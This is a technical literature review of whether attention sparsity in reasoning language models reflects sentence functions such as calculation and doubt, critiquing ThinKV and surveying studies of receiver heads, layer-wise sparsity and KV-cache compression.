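If each sentence's function were independent of the last, the chance that four in a row shared one of the eight functions would be the sum of the fourth powers of the functions' shares, about 1.4%. Merging the functions into three groups raises that chance only to about 9%. The groups are transition (uncertainty management, 14.0% of sentences), execution (active computation, 32.7%) and reasoning (the other six functions, 53.3%).

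Real traces are more orderly, because one calculation tends to follow another. But even if each sentence had an 80% chance of being in the same group as the one before it, only about half of all four-sentence windows would have all four sentences in the same group (0.8³ = 51%).

ThinKV's scale better suits longer phases that contain several kinds of sentence. Bogdan and colleagues divide one trace, about the number of binary digits in a base-16 number, into chunks such as preparing a formula, computing its value and verifying the result. Most chunks run from 4 to 14 sentences, or roughly 120 to 410 tokens at the average sentence length, which is close to the 100 to 300 tokens that Ramachandran and colleagues give for a segment. However, the chunk that points out a discrepancy between two answers is among the shortest, at four sentences. If that is typical, a 128-token schedule will separate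 doubt from the surrounding text less accurately than it separates calculation.

The claim has two versions to test. Sparsity might follow the function of each sentence, in which case the readings should change every few dozen tokens. Or it might follow the phase of reasoning and stay at one level through a calculation, even when the model generates a question partway through. The execution segment in the rhombus trace would count against the first version but could fit the second.

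### Reading step type from activations

The model's internal state does carry information about sentence function. In *Thought Anchors*, the researchers averaged the activations from the last of R1-Qwen-14B's 48 layers over each sentence, then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict which of the eight functions GPT-4o had assigned. The probe's macro-F1 score was 0.71. For one category, F1 is

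F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P, precision, is the fraction of the probe's predictions for that category that are correct, and R, recall, is the fraction of the category's sentences that it finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average over categories, so rare functions count as much as common ones. Guessing uniformly at random would score about 0.1 on these data. The probe identified 79% of uncertainty-management sentences and 74% of active-computation sentences, and did worse on functions that resemble each other.

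This score is a useful benchmark, with two reservations. The split between training and test data kept each trace's sentences together, but each problem had two traces, so the same problem could appear in both sets. The appendix also reports no baseline that uses only the words. Activations averaged over a sentence contain a lot of information about its words, and a classifier that only looked for "Wait" and equals signs might also do well.

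The probe's success with activations does not imply that sparsity would work too. The probe uses thousands of numbers per sentence, while ThinKV reduces the attention of four layers to one number and compares it with two thresholds. A model's activations could represent doubt clearly even if its attention stayed equally concentrated throughout.

Layer depth is another reason for caution. Chen's group plotted activations from the ends of paragraphs in a small Qwen reasoning model. Execution barely overlapped with the other two types at layer 20, but the early layers separated the three types poorly. Venhoff and colleagues excluded early layers when choosing where to steer, because activations there mostly represented individual tokens. In R1-Llama-8B, they chose layer 12 for all four behaviours they studied.

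One of ThinKV's two main plots shows layer 10 of that same model, which is close. The other shows layer 4 of the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers. If early layers in that model also deal mainly with individual tokens, the three levels in layer 4 could reflect types of token, such as digits, punctuation and ordinary words. This is only a suspicion, because attention patterns and activation directions are different things, but it is easy to test.

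### Attention concentration in studies from 2026

Several papers from 2026 relate attention entropy to reasoning, though at other scales. Li and colleagues come closest. They ranked the tokens within each response by normalised entropy and compared the most concentrated fifth with the most diffuse fifth, with controls for position and for uncertainty about the next token. But they didn't label the steps those tokens belonged to, and they caution against reading entropy as a direct measure of difficulty or importance.

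*$S^3$* (2026) compares four variants of a model by their attention entropy, averaged over layers 32 to 35. The variant with the most diffuse attention wrote the longest traces, and the one with the most concentrated attention reasoned more efficiently. *Attention Maps Know When to Think* finds that diffuse attention over an image, measured before reasoning begins, predicts that the example is hard and that a chain of thought will help. These results describe whole models and whole problems, so they cannot show how attention changes when a trace moves from calculation to doubt.

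Both papers associate diffuse attention with difficulty or uncertainty, whereas in ThinKV the segments labelled as doubt have the most concentrated attention. Li's group found a correlation of −0.19 between attention entropy and next-token uncertainty, which is weak evidence for ThinKV's pattern because uncertain tokens had slightly more concentrated attention. But the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variance, and next-token uncertainty is different from doubt expressed in the reasoning, since a model can assign a high probability to "Wait". The evidence on whether doubt goes with concentrated attention is too mixed to support ThinKV's ordering.

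### A fair test

A direct test would need no new methods. Two people would label every sentence of a few dozen traces as doubt, calculation or other reasoning, without seeing any sparsity values. Their agreement sets a limit on what any automatic label could be expected to achieve, and Cohen's kappa measures it with a correction for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With the three-group shares above, pₑ is 0.41, so labellers who agreed on 80% of sentences would have a kappa of 0.66.

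The researchers would choose layers and thresholds on one set of problems, fix them, and then label traces from other problems. They would keep the full cache, because deleting tokens changes sparsity. They would also measure sparsity at every decode step, so that errors caused by the 128-token schedule weren't mistaken for errors in the signal.

The results should include a confusion matrix, a table of how many sentences of each true type received each label. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because labelling every sentence as reasoning would be right 53% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.23. The matrix would also show which types can't be told apart by sparsity. For instance, sparsity might separate calculation from everything else, but not doubt from planning.

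Two baselines are essential: a classifier given only the words of a step, and another given only its position in the trace. Position alone is informative, since problem setup occurs on average about a tenth of the way through a trace and the final answer about nine tenths. Adding sparsity to a classifier that already uses both words and position would measure what sparsity contributes. If the score didn't improve, the sparsity levels might still be useful for compression, but they would give no reason to think that attention reveals more about a step than its wording and position do. A probe on activations, trained and tested on the same traces, would provide an upper point of comparison.

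The most informative comparison would be of the same token in different kinds of step. Commas and words such as "the" and "so" occur in every kind. If attention at those tokens were consistently narrower in steps that express doubt than in steps that calculate, at similar positions in the trace, the identity of the current token could not be the cause.

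## How sparsity changes with depth in other models

ThinKV measures sparsity in a few layers because the others don't show three clear levels of it. Other groups that have compared layers agree that attention is much more concentrated in some than in others, but they disagree about which ones.

In the study's two main plots, the layers with three sparsity levels sit at different relative depths. Layer 10 of R1-Llama-8B is about a third of the way up its 32 layers, while layer 4 of R1-Llama-70B is a twentieth of the way up its 80. A consistent relative depth across models would help ThinKV's case, because these layers might then be doing the same job in each model.

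### Layer by layer in Qwen3-VL-8B

The finding that a fifth of the reasoning tokens hold 80% of the weight comes from an April 2026 paper in which Dong and colleagues asked whether a large model could save time by reading a small model's reasoning instead of writing its own. In their example, the image shows a table fan and the question is whether this tool suits someone who feels very cold. The two-billion-parameter (2B) version of the model reasons that the fan would help the person warm up, and answers yes. The 8B version, using its own reasoning, correctly answers no.

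The researchers put each of these texts into the 8B model's prompt, asked for a short answer, and measured how the model distributed its attention across the reasoning tokens. Their derivation uses the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, and their measurements presumably do too. The table shows the 80% share among the reasoning tokens.

| Layer | 2B model's text (120 tokens) | 8B model's text (256 tokens) | Some of the highest-ranked tokens |
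|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 40.6% | "the", "a", commas |
| 6 | 21.7% | 16.4% | "the", "Therefore", "Conclusion" |
| 12 | 29.2% | 17.6% | "tool", "step", "think" |
| 18 | 28.3% | 21.1% | "suitable", "which", "very" |
| 24 | 24.2% | 21.1% | "suitable", "picture", "tool" |
| 30 | 27.5% | 25.0% | "suitable", "fan", "not" |
| 36 (last) | 53.3% | 46.9% | "fan", "the", "is" |

Layers 6 and 24 have similar shares but attend to different tokens. In layer 6, two occurrences of "the" receive about 35% of the weight in each text, so narrow attention can fall on a word with almost no content. In layer 24, the tokens with the most weight include words relevant to the question, such as "suitable" and "tool".

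The last layer looks diffuse by the 80% share, which counts only reasoning tokens, but most of its attention goes to other tokens, such as those in the instruction to answer. Suppose a layer divides 90% of its weight equally among five instruction tokens and the other 10% equally among 120 reasoning tokens. Then 96 of the 120 are needed to reach 80% of the weight on reasoning. ThinKV's 1% rule applies to the whole row, and under it the same layer has a sparsity of 96%, because every reasoning token falls below the cut-off. So the high shares in layer 36 don't imply low sparsity in ThinKV's sense.

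A larger sample suggests that 20% is a low estimate. On POPE, a set of 9,000 yes-or-no questions about images, Dong and colleagues used attention to select which reasoning tokens to pass on, again keeping enough tokens to account for 80% of the attention weight. They kept between about a third and nearly four fifths of the tokens, depending on the layer. Out of an average of 266 tokens, the counts were: 146 at layer 4, 154 at layer 8, 86 to 91 at layers 10 to 14, 121 at layer 16, 112 at layer 22 and 210 at layer 24. It is unclear whether these layers belong to the 2B or the 8B model, so the numbers may not be directly comparable with the table.

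The study also differs from ThinKV's in what the model was doing. Both Qwen versions are general instruction-following models that reasoned because the prompt told them to think step by step. The 8B model read a finished text instead of writing one, and the longer text would fill only two of ThinKV's 128-token labelling intervals. The measurement compares layers at one moment, so it doesn't show changes along a trace.

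### Are the first layers less sparse?

The diffuse first layer in the table fits an older generalisation that attention is spread more widely in early layers. Two 2024 methods for handling long inputs relied on it. Quest, which selects blocks of the cache to read at each step, kept full attention in the first two layers. PyramidKV gave lower layers a larger share of the cache, on the assumption that attention narrows steadily with depth.

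Some evidence from reasoning models is consistent with this. In *DELTA*, Entezari Zarch, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the early layers of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as attending mainly to nearby tokens, with weak and diffuse attention to the rest. They describe deeper layers as concentrating on a few distant tokens. They illustrate this with two attention maps, from decode steps 900 and 1,000 of one sequence.

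In what appears to be the same model, Zeng and colleagues found that the trend depended on the prompt. Sparsity rose steadily with depth in one trace and fluctuated unpredictably in another. In R1-Llama-8B, the early and late layers were sparse and the middle layers were dense, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the table for Qwen3-VL-8B. These three traces, two from Qwen and one from Llama, show that sparsity does not always change with depth in the same way, but they are too few to establish a new rule.

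Part of that reversal may come from differences in how sparsity was measured. Zeng's group used Hoyer sparsity, which is calculated over the whole attention row, so a last layer that focuses on a few instruction tokens would count as sparse. This would not explain why the middle layers differ.

*Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) examines how sparsity changes with depth by degrading one layer at a time. In that layer, each token reads one randomly drawn earlier token. The other layers keep 16 draws in DeepSeek 7B, which has 28 layers, and 256 in Llama 8B. If the draws follow the attention weights, this should do little harm in a layer that already focuses on one token and a lot in a layer with diffuse attention.

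On school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, Llama 8B was extremely sensitive to this treatment in its first layer only. That could be compatible with the sparse early layers that Zeng's group saw, since one dense layer is easy to miss in a 32-layer heatmap. DeepSeek 7B was sensitive in layers 12 to 18 but not in its early and final layers, which the paper doesn't explain. The test doesn't measure sparsity alone, because the damage also depends on how much the rest of the model relies on a layer, and the two models had different sampling budgets. Still, the results don't support the idea that the first layers are always the ones that need broad attention.

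Newer systems, including DELTA and the one described in *Less Is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), have kept Quest's exemption for the first two layers. Their designers may have copied it as a safe default, so it isn't necessarily independent evidence that those layers are dense. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the exemption on Qwen3-4B in *Sparse Attention Adaptation for Long Reasoning*, the conference version of the SeerAttention-R paper. The exemption improved Quest's accuracy on AIME problems considerably, but SeerAttention-R's only marginally.

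The two methods had the same token budgets but chose tokens differently. Quest estimates a block's importance from the largest and smallest key values in it, while SeerAttention-R trains a small network to predict which blocks the model would attend to. If the first two layers needed thousands of weakly weighted tokens, full attention there should have helped both methods. More likely, these layers can work with a limited selection of tokens, but Quest's estimate often picks the wrong blocks. Quest's need for full attention in these layers is therefore poor evidence that their sparsity is low.

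### Which layer's choices are useful to others

Entezari Zarch and colleagues found that neighbouring layers attend most to largely the same tokens. In their system, a few layers, such as layers 2 and 14, therefore select tokens from the full context, and the layers in between reuse the selection.

Yang and colleagues use a similar scheme, with one selection near the start and a second higher up. They tried the second selection at four depths in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with a budget of 2,000 tokens per decode step.

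| Layer of the second selection | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| 5 | 53.3% |
| 12 | 73.0% |
| 18 | 71.7% |
| 30 | 63.2% |
| Full attention throughout | 74.5% |

Every sparse run had the same budget, so these differences reflect which tokens each layer selected and how many later layers used that selection. A selection made at layer 30 comes too late for most layers to use, while one made at layer 5 comes early enough but apparently picks tokens that suit the later layers poorly.

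Layer 12 also worked best for Qwen3-14B and R1-Llama-8B in a simpler test, retrieving a fact from a long text. The team used layer 13 for two Llama models of similar size without reasoning training, so the useful depth probably depends more on the base model than on reasoning training. For Qwen3-4B, layers 12 and 20 performed about equally well, and the team used layer 20 to show that the method generalised.

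The most consistent depth result here, found in both the Qwen and Llama families, is that a layer about a third of the way up is useful for selecting tokens. In R1-Llama-8B, ThinKV's layer 10 and the layer Venhoff and colleagues use for steering, layer 12, are both close to that depth. Attention there may therefore carry information that much of the model uses. But layer 4 of R1-Llama-70B is an exception, and a layer can select useful tokens without having three levels of sparsity.

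Neither SeerAttention-R nor *Less Is More* plots natural sparsity against depth. *Less Is More* maps the tokens each head attends to most, but only for layer 4 of Qwen3-8B. The maps show that the heads' top tokens overlap at several points along a trace, but not how that overlap changes from layer to layer.

### Differences between Qwen and Llama models

The clearest contrast between the two families is in their receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few particular earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues scored every head in R1-Qwen-14B for this behaviour. Scores rose with depth and were especially high for some heads in the late layers. The 512 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,920, included most of the heads in some late layers. R1-Llama-8B also had receiver heads, but its scores did not rise with depth.

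Both models learned to reason from R1's traces, and the researchers gave them the same problems, so neither the traces nor the problems explain the difference. Other possible causes include the base model's training data, its size (14 billion parameters against 8 billion) and its number of layers (48 against 32), but two models are too few to separate their effects.

Late layers can have more receiver heads without being sparser. A head that always attends to the previous token has very sparse rows, but it wouldn't count as a receiver head because it doesn't consistently focus on particular sentences. The Qwen result shows that selective attention to particular sentences becomes more common with depth. This resembles the distant focus in the DELTA maps, but it is a separate measurement.

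Other work also finds that the pattern varies between model families. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) maps average attention entropy by layer and head. Two Qwen3 models of different sizes, with the same number of layers and heads, had very similar maps, while Llama 3.2 1B had a different one. The paper concludes that the pattern is closely related to the architecture. That is plausible, but models in one family usually share training data and methods too, which could also explain the similarity. Either way, repeating a result in a second Qwen model is a weaker test than repeating it in another family.

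Training on longer texts also raises the overall level of sparsity. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* reports this at all five test lengths, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. It is therefore safer to compare two models by the shape of their depth curves, such as where sparsity peaks, than by the height of those curves.

### Layers with a built-in limit

A model's architecture partly determines how sparsity changes with depth before training begins. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models alternate layers with full attention and layers that can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. The layers with this limit can't attend to an older result, however relevant it is.

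DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, has a different limit. A small trained component scores the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. Gao and colleagues note that both this system and SeerAttention-R use the model's own attention to learn what to select.

These limits impose a minimum sparsity if the researcher counts every token the layer can't read as having zero weight:

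| Tokens in the context | Minimum sparsity, 128-token window | Minimum sparsity, 2,048-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.2% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 97.4% | 59.0% |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 79.5% |
| 30,000 | 99.6% | 93.2% |

Both minimums rise as the text grows, even if attention among the readable tokens stays the same. In a model that mixes windowed and full layers, the windowed ones would also form a high-sparsity cluster. A cap can instead make layers look more alike, because a layer that would otherwise use 2,500 tokens and one that would use 5,000 are both limited to 2,048.

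Counting only the tokens a layer can read removes the artificial minimum but doesn't make the layers fully comparable. A windowed row has at most 128 entries, all recent, so its sparsity can change only in steps of about 0.8 percentage points. A full row of 10,000 entries contains thousands of old tokens that may be irrelevant to the current one, which tends to raise its sparsity. The fairest comparison is between layers of the same type at the same context length.

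This matters for ThinKV because Ramachandran and colleagues use GPT-OSS-20B to illustrate layers without three clear levels. Half of its 24 layers are windowed, with a window as long as one labelling interval, so they can't widen their attention to cover a 300-token segment. If the ambiguous layers were the windowed ones, the architecture would explain the ambiguity, and only the full-attention layers would be a fair test of the three levels.

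### Depth patterns and changes along a trace

Differences between layers and changes over time can both produce several levels of sparsity. One can separate them by writing the sparsity of layer ℓ at decode step t as

s(ℓ, t) = μ + a_ℓ + b_t + c_ℓt

Here μ is the overall average, a_ℓ is how far layer ℓ's average lies above or below μ, b_t is a change that all layers share at step t, and c_ℓt is the remaining variation specific to layer ℓ at step t. Depth studies estimate a_ℓ. ThinKV's interpretation depends on b_t and c_ℓt, because its labels have to change as the model generates text.

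Suppose three layers stay at 80%, 90% and 97% sparsity throughout a trace. A histogram that pools them has three peaks, which could be mistaken for changes over time. ThinKV avoids this error by making a separate histogram for each layer. Conversely, layers can have the same average sparsity but move between levels at different times.

Entezari Zarch and colleagues also distinguish the narrowing of attention with depth from what they call sequential drift, the gradual movement of the most attended positions between steps 900 and 1,000. This drift can occur without changing sparsity.

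Two depth patterns recur in both families. Neighbouring layers agree, which the selection methods exploit, and there is a useful selection layer about a third of the way up. Diffuse attention in the very first layer is common but not universal. The increase in receiver heads towards the late layers has appeared only in a Qwen model, and the dense middle layers only in a single Llama trace. These patterns can't be used to predict which layers of a new model would have three levels, so ThinKV needs to calibrate each model separately. They also aren't evidence for or against three kinds of thought, since a_ℓ stays the same whether the model is calculating or expressing doubt.

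## What individual attention heads show about sentences and tokens

Most of the evidence that attention gives structure to a reasoning trace comes from individual heads, which a layer average blends together. Several teams have found heads that focus on particular sentences or tokens. Most of these studies measure how much attention an earlier token or sentence gets from the text that follows it, whereas sparsity depends on how many earlier tokens the current token attends to.

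### How to find a receiver head

To find receiver heads, which keep returning to the same few sentences, Bogdan and colleagues used their 20 traces from R1-Qwen-14B. The traces cover ten problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each trace and each head, the method has three steps:

1. Average the token weights into a sentence-by-sentence table. The entry for sentences i and j is the mean weight that tokens in sentence i give to tokens in the earlier sentence j.
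2. Give each sentence j a score, the average of its entries over all sentences at least four later. Leaving out the nearest sentences keeps the focus on long-range attention.
3. Calculate the kurtosis of the scores, which measures how far a few sentences stand out from the rest.

For n sentences with scores v₁ to vₙ, mean v̄ and standard deviation σ,

kurtosis = (1 / n) Σⱼ ((vⱼ − v̄) / σ)⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 5 of 100 sentences share one high score and the other 95 share a low one, the kurtosis is 18, but it falls to 1 if the sentences are split evenly between the two scores. The researchers average each head's kurtosis over the traces and call the heads with the highest averages receiver heads. They set no fixed threshold and used the top 16, 32 or 64 heads for different analyses.

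Multiplying every attention score by the same number leaves kurtosis unchanged, so a head could give 99% of its attention to the prompt and still qualify as a receiver head because of how it distributes the remaining 1%.

If receiver heads are a real feature of the model, the same heads should stand out on different problems. Bogdan's group calculated each head's kurtosis on each half of the problems and found a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, scores from all ten problems would have a reliability of about 0.80. That is good for such a small sample, though the ranking of heads still varies somewhat from problem to problem.

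Receiver heads also tend to attend to the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the average correlation between two heads' sentence scores was 0.60. But randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Features such as a sentence's position or punctuation may attract attention from heads of every kind.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making a model's traces harder for others to train on, uses the same approach to find key sentences in traces from R1-Qwen-7B. This shows that other researchers find the method useful, but it doesn't independently test whether the sentences matter.

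### Which sentences receive the attention

In R1-Qwen-14B, receiver heads gave the most attention to sentences that plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and very little to sentences that calculate. The ordering was the same in R1-Llama-8B when the researchers used its top 64 heads. The differences looked smaller on the plot for that model, but each of the three types still scored significantly higher than both calculation and fact retrieval.

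One explanation is that plans and doubts are more useful than arithmetic for generating later text. In the trace about the binary digits of a base-16 number, the model writes a dozen sentences of multiplication and addition to reach 419,430. The intermediate products are of little use once it has that total, but the sentence that proposes converting to decimal sets up everything after it.

Attention from the top 32 heads peaked at sentences that start a computation or state a key result. Bogdan's group used these peaks to divide the trace into chunks, so the similarity in length between these chunks and ThinKV's segments is not an independent check on ThinKV.

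These results group sentences differently from ThinKV. Planning, doubt and checking receive a lot of attention, while calculation and fact retrieval receive little. This is closer to two groups than ThinKV's three, and the high-attention group combines sentences that ThinKV would split between its reasoning and transition types.

The results also don't confirm that attention is narrowest during doubt. A sentence such as "Wait, is that always the case?" could attend widely to the whole trace so far and then receive concentrated attention from later sentences, which would give its rows low sparsity and its column a high score. A calculation could do the opposite, attending to two numbers and then receiving no attention. The receiver-head scores are compatible with ThinKV's ordering of the three types, the reverse ordering, or no difference in sparsity.

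### Reasoning models and their base models

To test whether reasoning training creates this selectivity, Bogdan and colleagues fed the finished traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, identified its receiver heads, and compared it with the reasoning model. Both models read the same text, so any difference must come from the models themselves.

The researchers ranked the sentences by their average score from each model's top 16 heads. Sentences in the highest percentile received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. Lower-ranked sentences received less than in the base model, so the reasoning model concentrated its attention on fewer sentences. The comparison matches sentences by rank, so the most-attended sentences may differ between the models. The highest percentile also contains only a few sentences, at most about 29 if the researchers pooled all 20 traces.

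The same test found no difference between R1-Llama-8B and its base model, so Bogdan and colleagues call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous". One positive and one negative result don't show that reasoning training generally increases this kind of focus. R1-Llama-8B is also ThinKV's main example. The negative result doesn't rule out a difference in sparsity between the two models, but it makes one less safe to assume.

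Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used circuit analysis to compare reasoning models with base models. They estimated how much each connection between a model's components affects its next-token predictions, kept the most influential ones, and listed the heads that remained. After the base model was trained on another model's traces, about two-thirds of its original heads were still on the list, along with many new ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added far fewer heads, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated.

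This suggests that reasoning training mostly adds to mechanisms the base model already has, but the comparison used different text for each model. Park and colleagues traced the heads behind openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" in the reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" in the base model. Some of the new heads may therefore help produce a conversational style and have no special role in reasoning.

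They also examined models that can switch thinking on or off, and found no heads exclusive to the thinking mode. With thinking off, the models used a broader set of heads. If this is typical, a model need not have separate attention heads for its chain of thought.

### A rhythm of planning and anchor tokens

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, looked for structure at a much finer scale, between individual tokens. Their main analysis uses Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model has had no instruction or reasoning training, so any structure they found there was present before reasoning training.

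They first measured how far back each head attends on average:

d = (1 / |R|) Σₜ Σₛ a(t, s) × (t − s)

R is the set of tokens in the response, |R| is the number of tokens in R, and a(t, s) is the weight that token t gives to the earlier token s. A head that always attends to the previous token has d = 1. The team called the 30% of heads with the smallest d "local" and the 30% with the largest d "global", and averaged the attention maps within each group.

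The local heads usually attend to the last few tokens but reach further back at the start of a new phrase. To capture this, Li and colleagues defined the windowed average attention distance, or WAAD:

WAAD(t) = Σₛ a_local(t, s) × min(t − s, W)

Here a_local is the average weight over the local heads, and W, set to 10, is the largest distance counted for any token. Suppose a token gives 70% of its attention to the previous token, 20% to the one before that and 10% to a token 50 positions back. Its WAAD is 0.7 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.1. Without the limit it would be 6.1, mostly because of the distant token. A token that gives 30% to its predecessor and 70% to tokens at least ten positions back has a WAAD of 7.3.

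The global heads show vertical stripes on an attention map, where many later tokens attend to the same earlier one. Future attention influence, or FAI, measures how much attention token s receives from them:

FAI(s) = average of a_global(t, s) over later tokens t

In the analysis, this average runs to the end of the response, but in the team's training experiments it covers only tokens 10 to 100 positions later.

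According to Li and colleagues, reasoning follows a repeating two-part pattern. First, a "preplan" token, which has a peak in WAAD, gathers context from further back and introduces the next step. An "anchor" token then appears at the same position or just after it, with a peak in FAI because later tokens keep attending to it. The table shows the main results from 70 GSM8K problems, along with replications on general question answering and on Llama 3.1 8B. Figures in brackets are the values expected by chance or, for entropy, the average over all tokens.

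| Measurement | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, question answering | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy at WAAD peaks | 0.36 (0.24) | 0.71 (0.53) | 0.31 (0.24) |
| Receiver-head peaks that are also global-head peaks | 60.8% (22.4%) | 64.8% (20.3%) | 72.3% (24.2%) |
| FAI peaks at or just after a WAAD peak | 52.5% (36.9%) | 49.0% (36.9%) | 40.2% (30.0%) |

The strongest result is that receiver heads, chosen for how selective they are, and global heads, chosen for how far back they attend, pick out many of the same tokens. The overlap also shows that heads with the receiver pattern exist in a model without reasoning training.

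The rhythm itself is weaker. In the mathematics problems, about 53% of anchor tokens come at or just after a preplan token, compared with 37% by chance. On Llama the excess over chance is only about ten percentage points. The chance rate for question answering is identical to the one for mathematics to two decimal places, which suggests that it was reused rather than recalculated.

The 22.4% chance rate in the mathematics column is the share of all tokens that count as global-head peaks, so anchors make up more than a fifth of the response. If "just after" means the next token, the 36.9% chance rate implies that a WAAD peak occurs about every five tokens, which is roughly the length of a phrase. Each of ThinKV's much longer segments would contain dozens of these peaks, so the peaks aren't evidence that longer phases exist.

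The example that Li and colleagues plot is also very short, because they chose the problem with the shortest correct response. In it, the model works out that Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has 23. The response is roughly as long as one ThinKV labelling interval and contains no doubt or backtracking. A long trace may have the same phrase-level rhythm plus larger structures that this analysis couldn't detect.

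*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* found slightly more concentrated attention at uncertain tokens. This is consistent with uncertain tokens tending to attend further back, because a token can focus narrowly on a distant part of the text. A WAAD peak could therefore raise or lower a layer's sparsity.

Li and colleagues describe the pattern as a regularity that helps to decide which tokens to reinforce in training, not as a complete theory of reasoning. Names such as "semantic anchor" still suggest more than this, and they fit poorly with the commas, full stops and line breaks that also attract unusually high attention in their examples.

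### Tokens that fade and tokens that return

FAI and receiver-head scores average over later text, so they can't show whether a token keeps its importance. A sentence that receives a weight of 0.04 from the first quarter of the later text and nothing afterwards has the same average as one that receives 0.01 throughout.

*Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents RaaS, a system for shrinking the KV cache. It also describes two patterns in how attention to a token changes during generation. Milestone tokens receive high attention after they appear, then gradually and permanently lose it. Phoenix tokens receive little attention for so long that a compression system might delete them, and then become important again. Most phoenix tokens are in the original question.

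Hu and colleagues compare milestones to lemmas, the intermediate results in a mathematical proof. In their example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It calculates the distance (3) and the angle (π/2), combines them into a pair, and then repeats the pair as its final answer. Tokens from the early steps receive high attention until the model has written the pair. By the final answer, attention has shifted from those tokens to the ones around the pair.

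To see how common these patterns are, the team inspected attention maps by eye, covering the model's 784 heads and 100 problems from MATH-500:

- 20% to 25% of the maps contained milestone tokens.
- 1% to 2% contained phoenix tokens that had been inactive for more than 128 decode steps.
- More than 70% followed what the team calls a lazy pattern, with attention mainly on the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

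These figures are rough. Inspecting every head on every problem would mean looking at 78,400 maps, and the paper doesn't give a numerical rule for when a fading column counts as a milestone or compare judgements from different people. The team proposes the lemma analogy as an explanation and illustrates it with examples, but they didn't check how many milestones state an intermediate result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also writes fairly short solutions, so the proportions may differ in R1-style traces.

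Even so, the account describes a kind of organisation that measuring sparsity can completely fail to detect. If a head's attention moves from three numbers in one step of a proof to three numbers in the next, its sparsity barely changes.

### Heads that read the trace while the model answers

Two other studies measure attention after the trace is complete, while the model writes its final answer. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly answer tokens attend to the trace, using 100 responses to MATH-500 problems per model. They call the heads where this attention is strongest reasoning-focus heads. The top ten in each model were mostly in the middle layers.

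| Model | Layers in the model | Main range of the top ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32 | 8 to 16 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 28 | 14 to 22 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 12 to 20 |

Total attention to the trace is an imperfect criterion, because a long trace receives a lot of attention even from a head that spreads its attention evenly. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in some early-layer heads, which attended almost uniformly to punctuation and prepositions. The middle-layer heads were more selective. Very few of them were also induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, or retrieval heads, which fetch facts from long texts.

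Zhang's group plotted one middle-layer head from each model on three problems. In most of the nine plots, attention moved steadily forward through the trace as the model wrote its answer. It often stopped near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished one solution and begun to check it or try another. Some plots showed several parallel paths, as if the head were attending to two versions of the solution at once. But attention sometimes continued past the first "wait", which can also occur in the middle of a solution.

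Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, tested whether such heads distinguish essential steps from redundant ones. They took 300 fairly easy questions and asked three language models to label each step in R1-Qwen-1.5B's traces, keeping only the steps on which all three agreed. For each head, they scored every step by the attention its tokens received from the final answer, and counted how often an essential step scored higher than a redundant one. The best head scored the essential step higher 95% of the time in R1-Qwen-1.5B and 96% in R1-Qwen-7B. Most heads did no better than chance (50%).

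This is strong evidence that a few heads carry information about which steps the answer uses, but weaker evidence about how the model organised the trace while writing it. An answer usually restates the essential steps and leaves out the redundant ones, so a head that helps restate earlier text would score well even if it played no part in the original reasoning. ThinKV measures attention during the trace, when the model doesn't yet have information about which steps the answer will use.

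Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the trace affects the answer. They wrote paired questions, such as "Does a pentagon have 5 or 6 sides?" and "Does a hexagon have 5 or 6 sides?" While the model processed one question and its reasoning, they replaced its activations at a key reasoning token with those from the other question. This moved the prediction by up to about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer flipped. The effect passed from the reasoning token to the answer tokens in the middle layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. But the test doesn't show that those heads carried the information, because the team replaced each token's entire state at a given layer, not the output of particular heads.

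Names for heads also vary between papers. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) describes anchor heads, in which each token attends mainly to itself, in the last layer of Qwen3-8B. These are unrelated to the anchor tokens of Li and colleagues, which are more like the paper's aggregation heads, in which many later tokens attend to a newly derived fact. Nguyen and colleagues saw these patterns in logic problems with heavily structured prompts, so the patterns may not occur in ordinary traces.

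### What a layer average hides

Only a minority of heads show the patterns described above, and averaging across heads can hide them. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B and found that every head needed an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a large weight whatever its content. A third of the heads carried half of the attention that didn't go to sinks. Mistral-7B isn't a reasoning model, but together with the lazy maps that Hu and colleagues describe, these results suggest that an average mostly reflects attention to the first token and to recent text.

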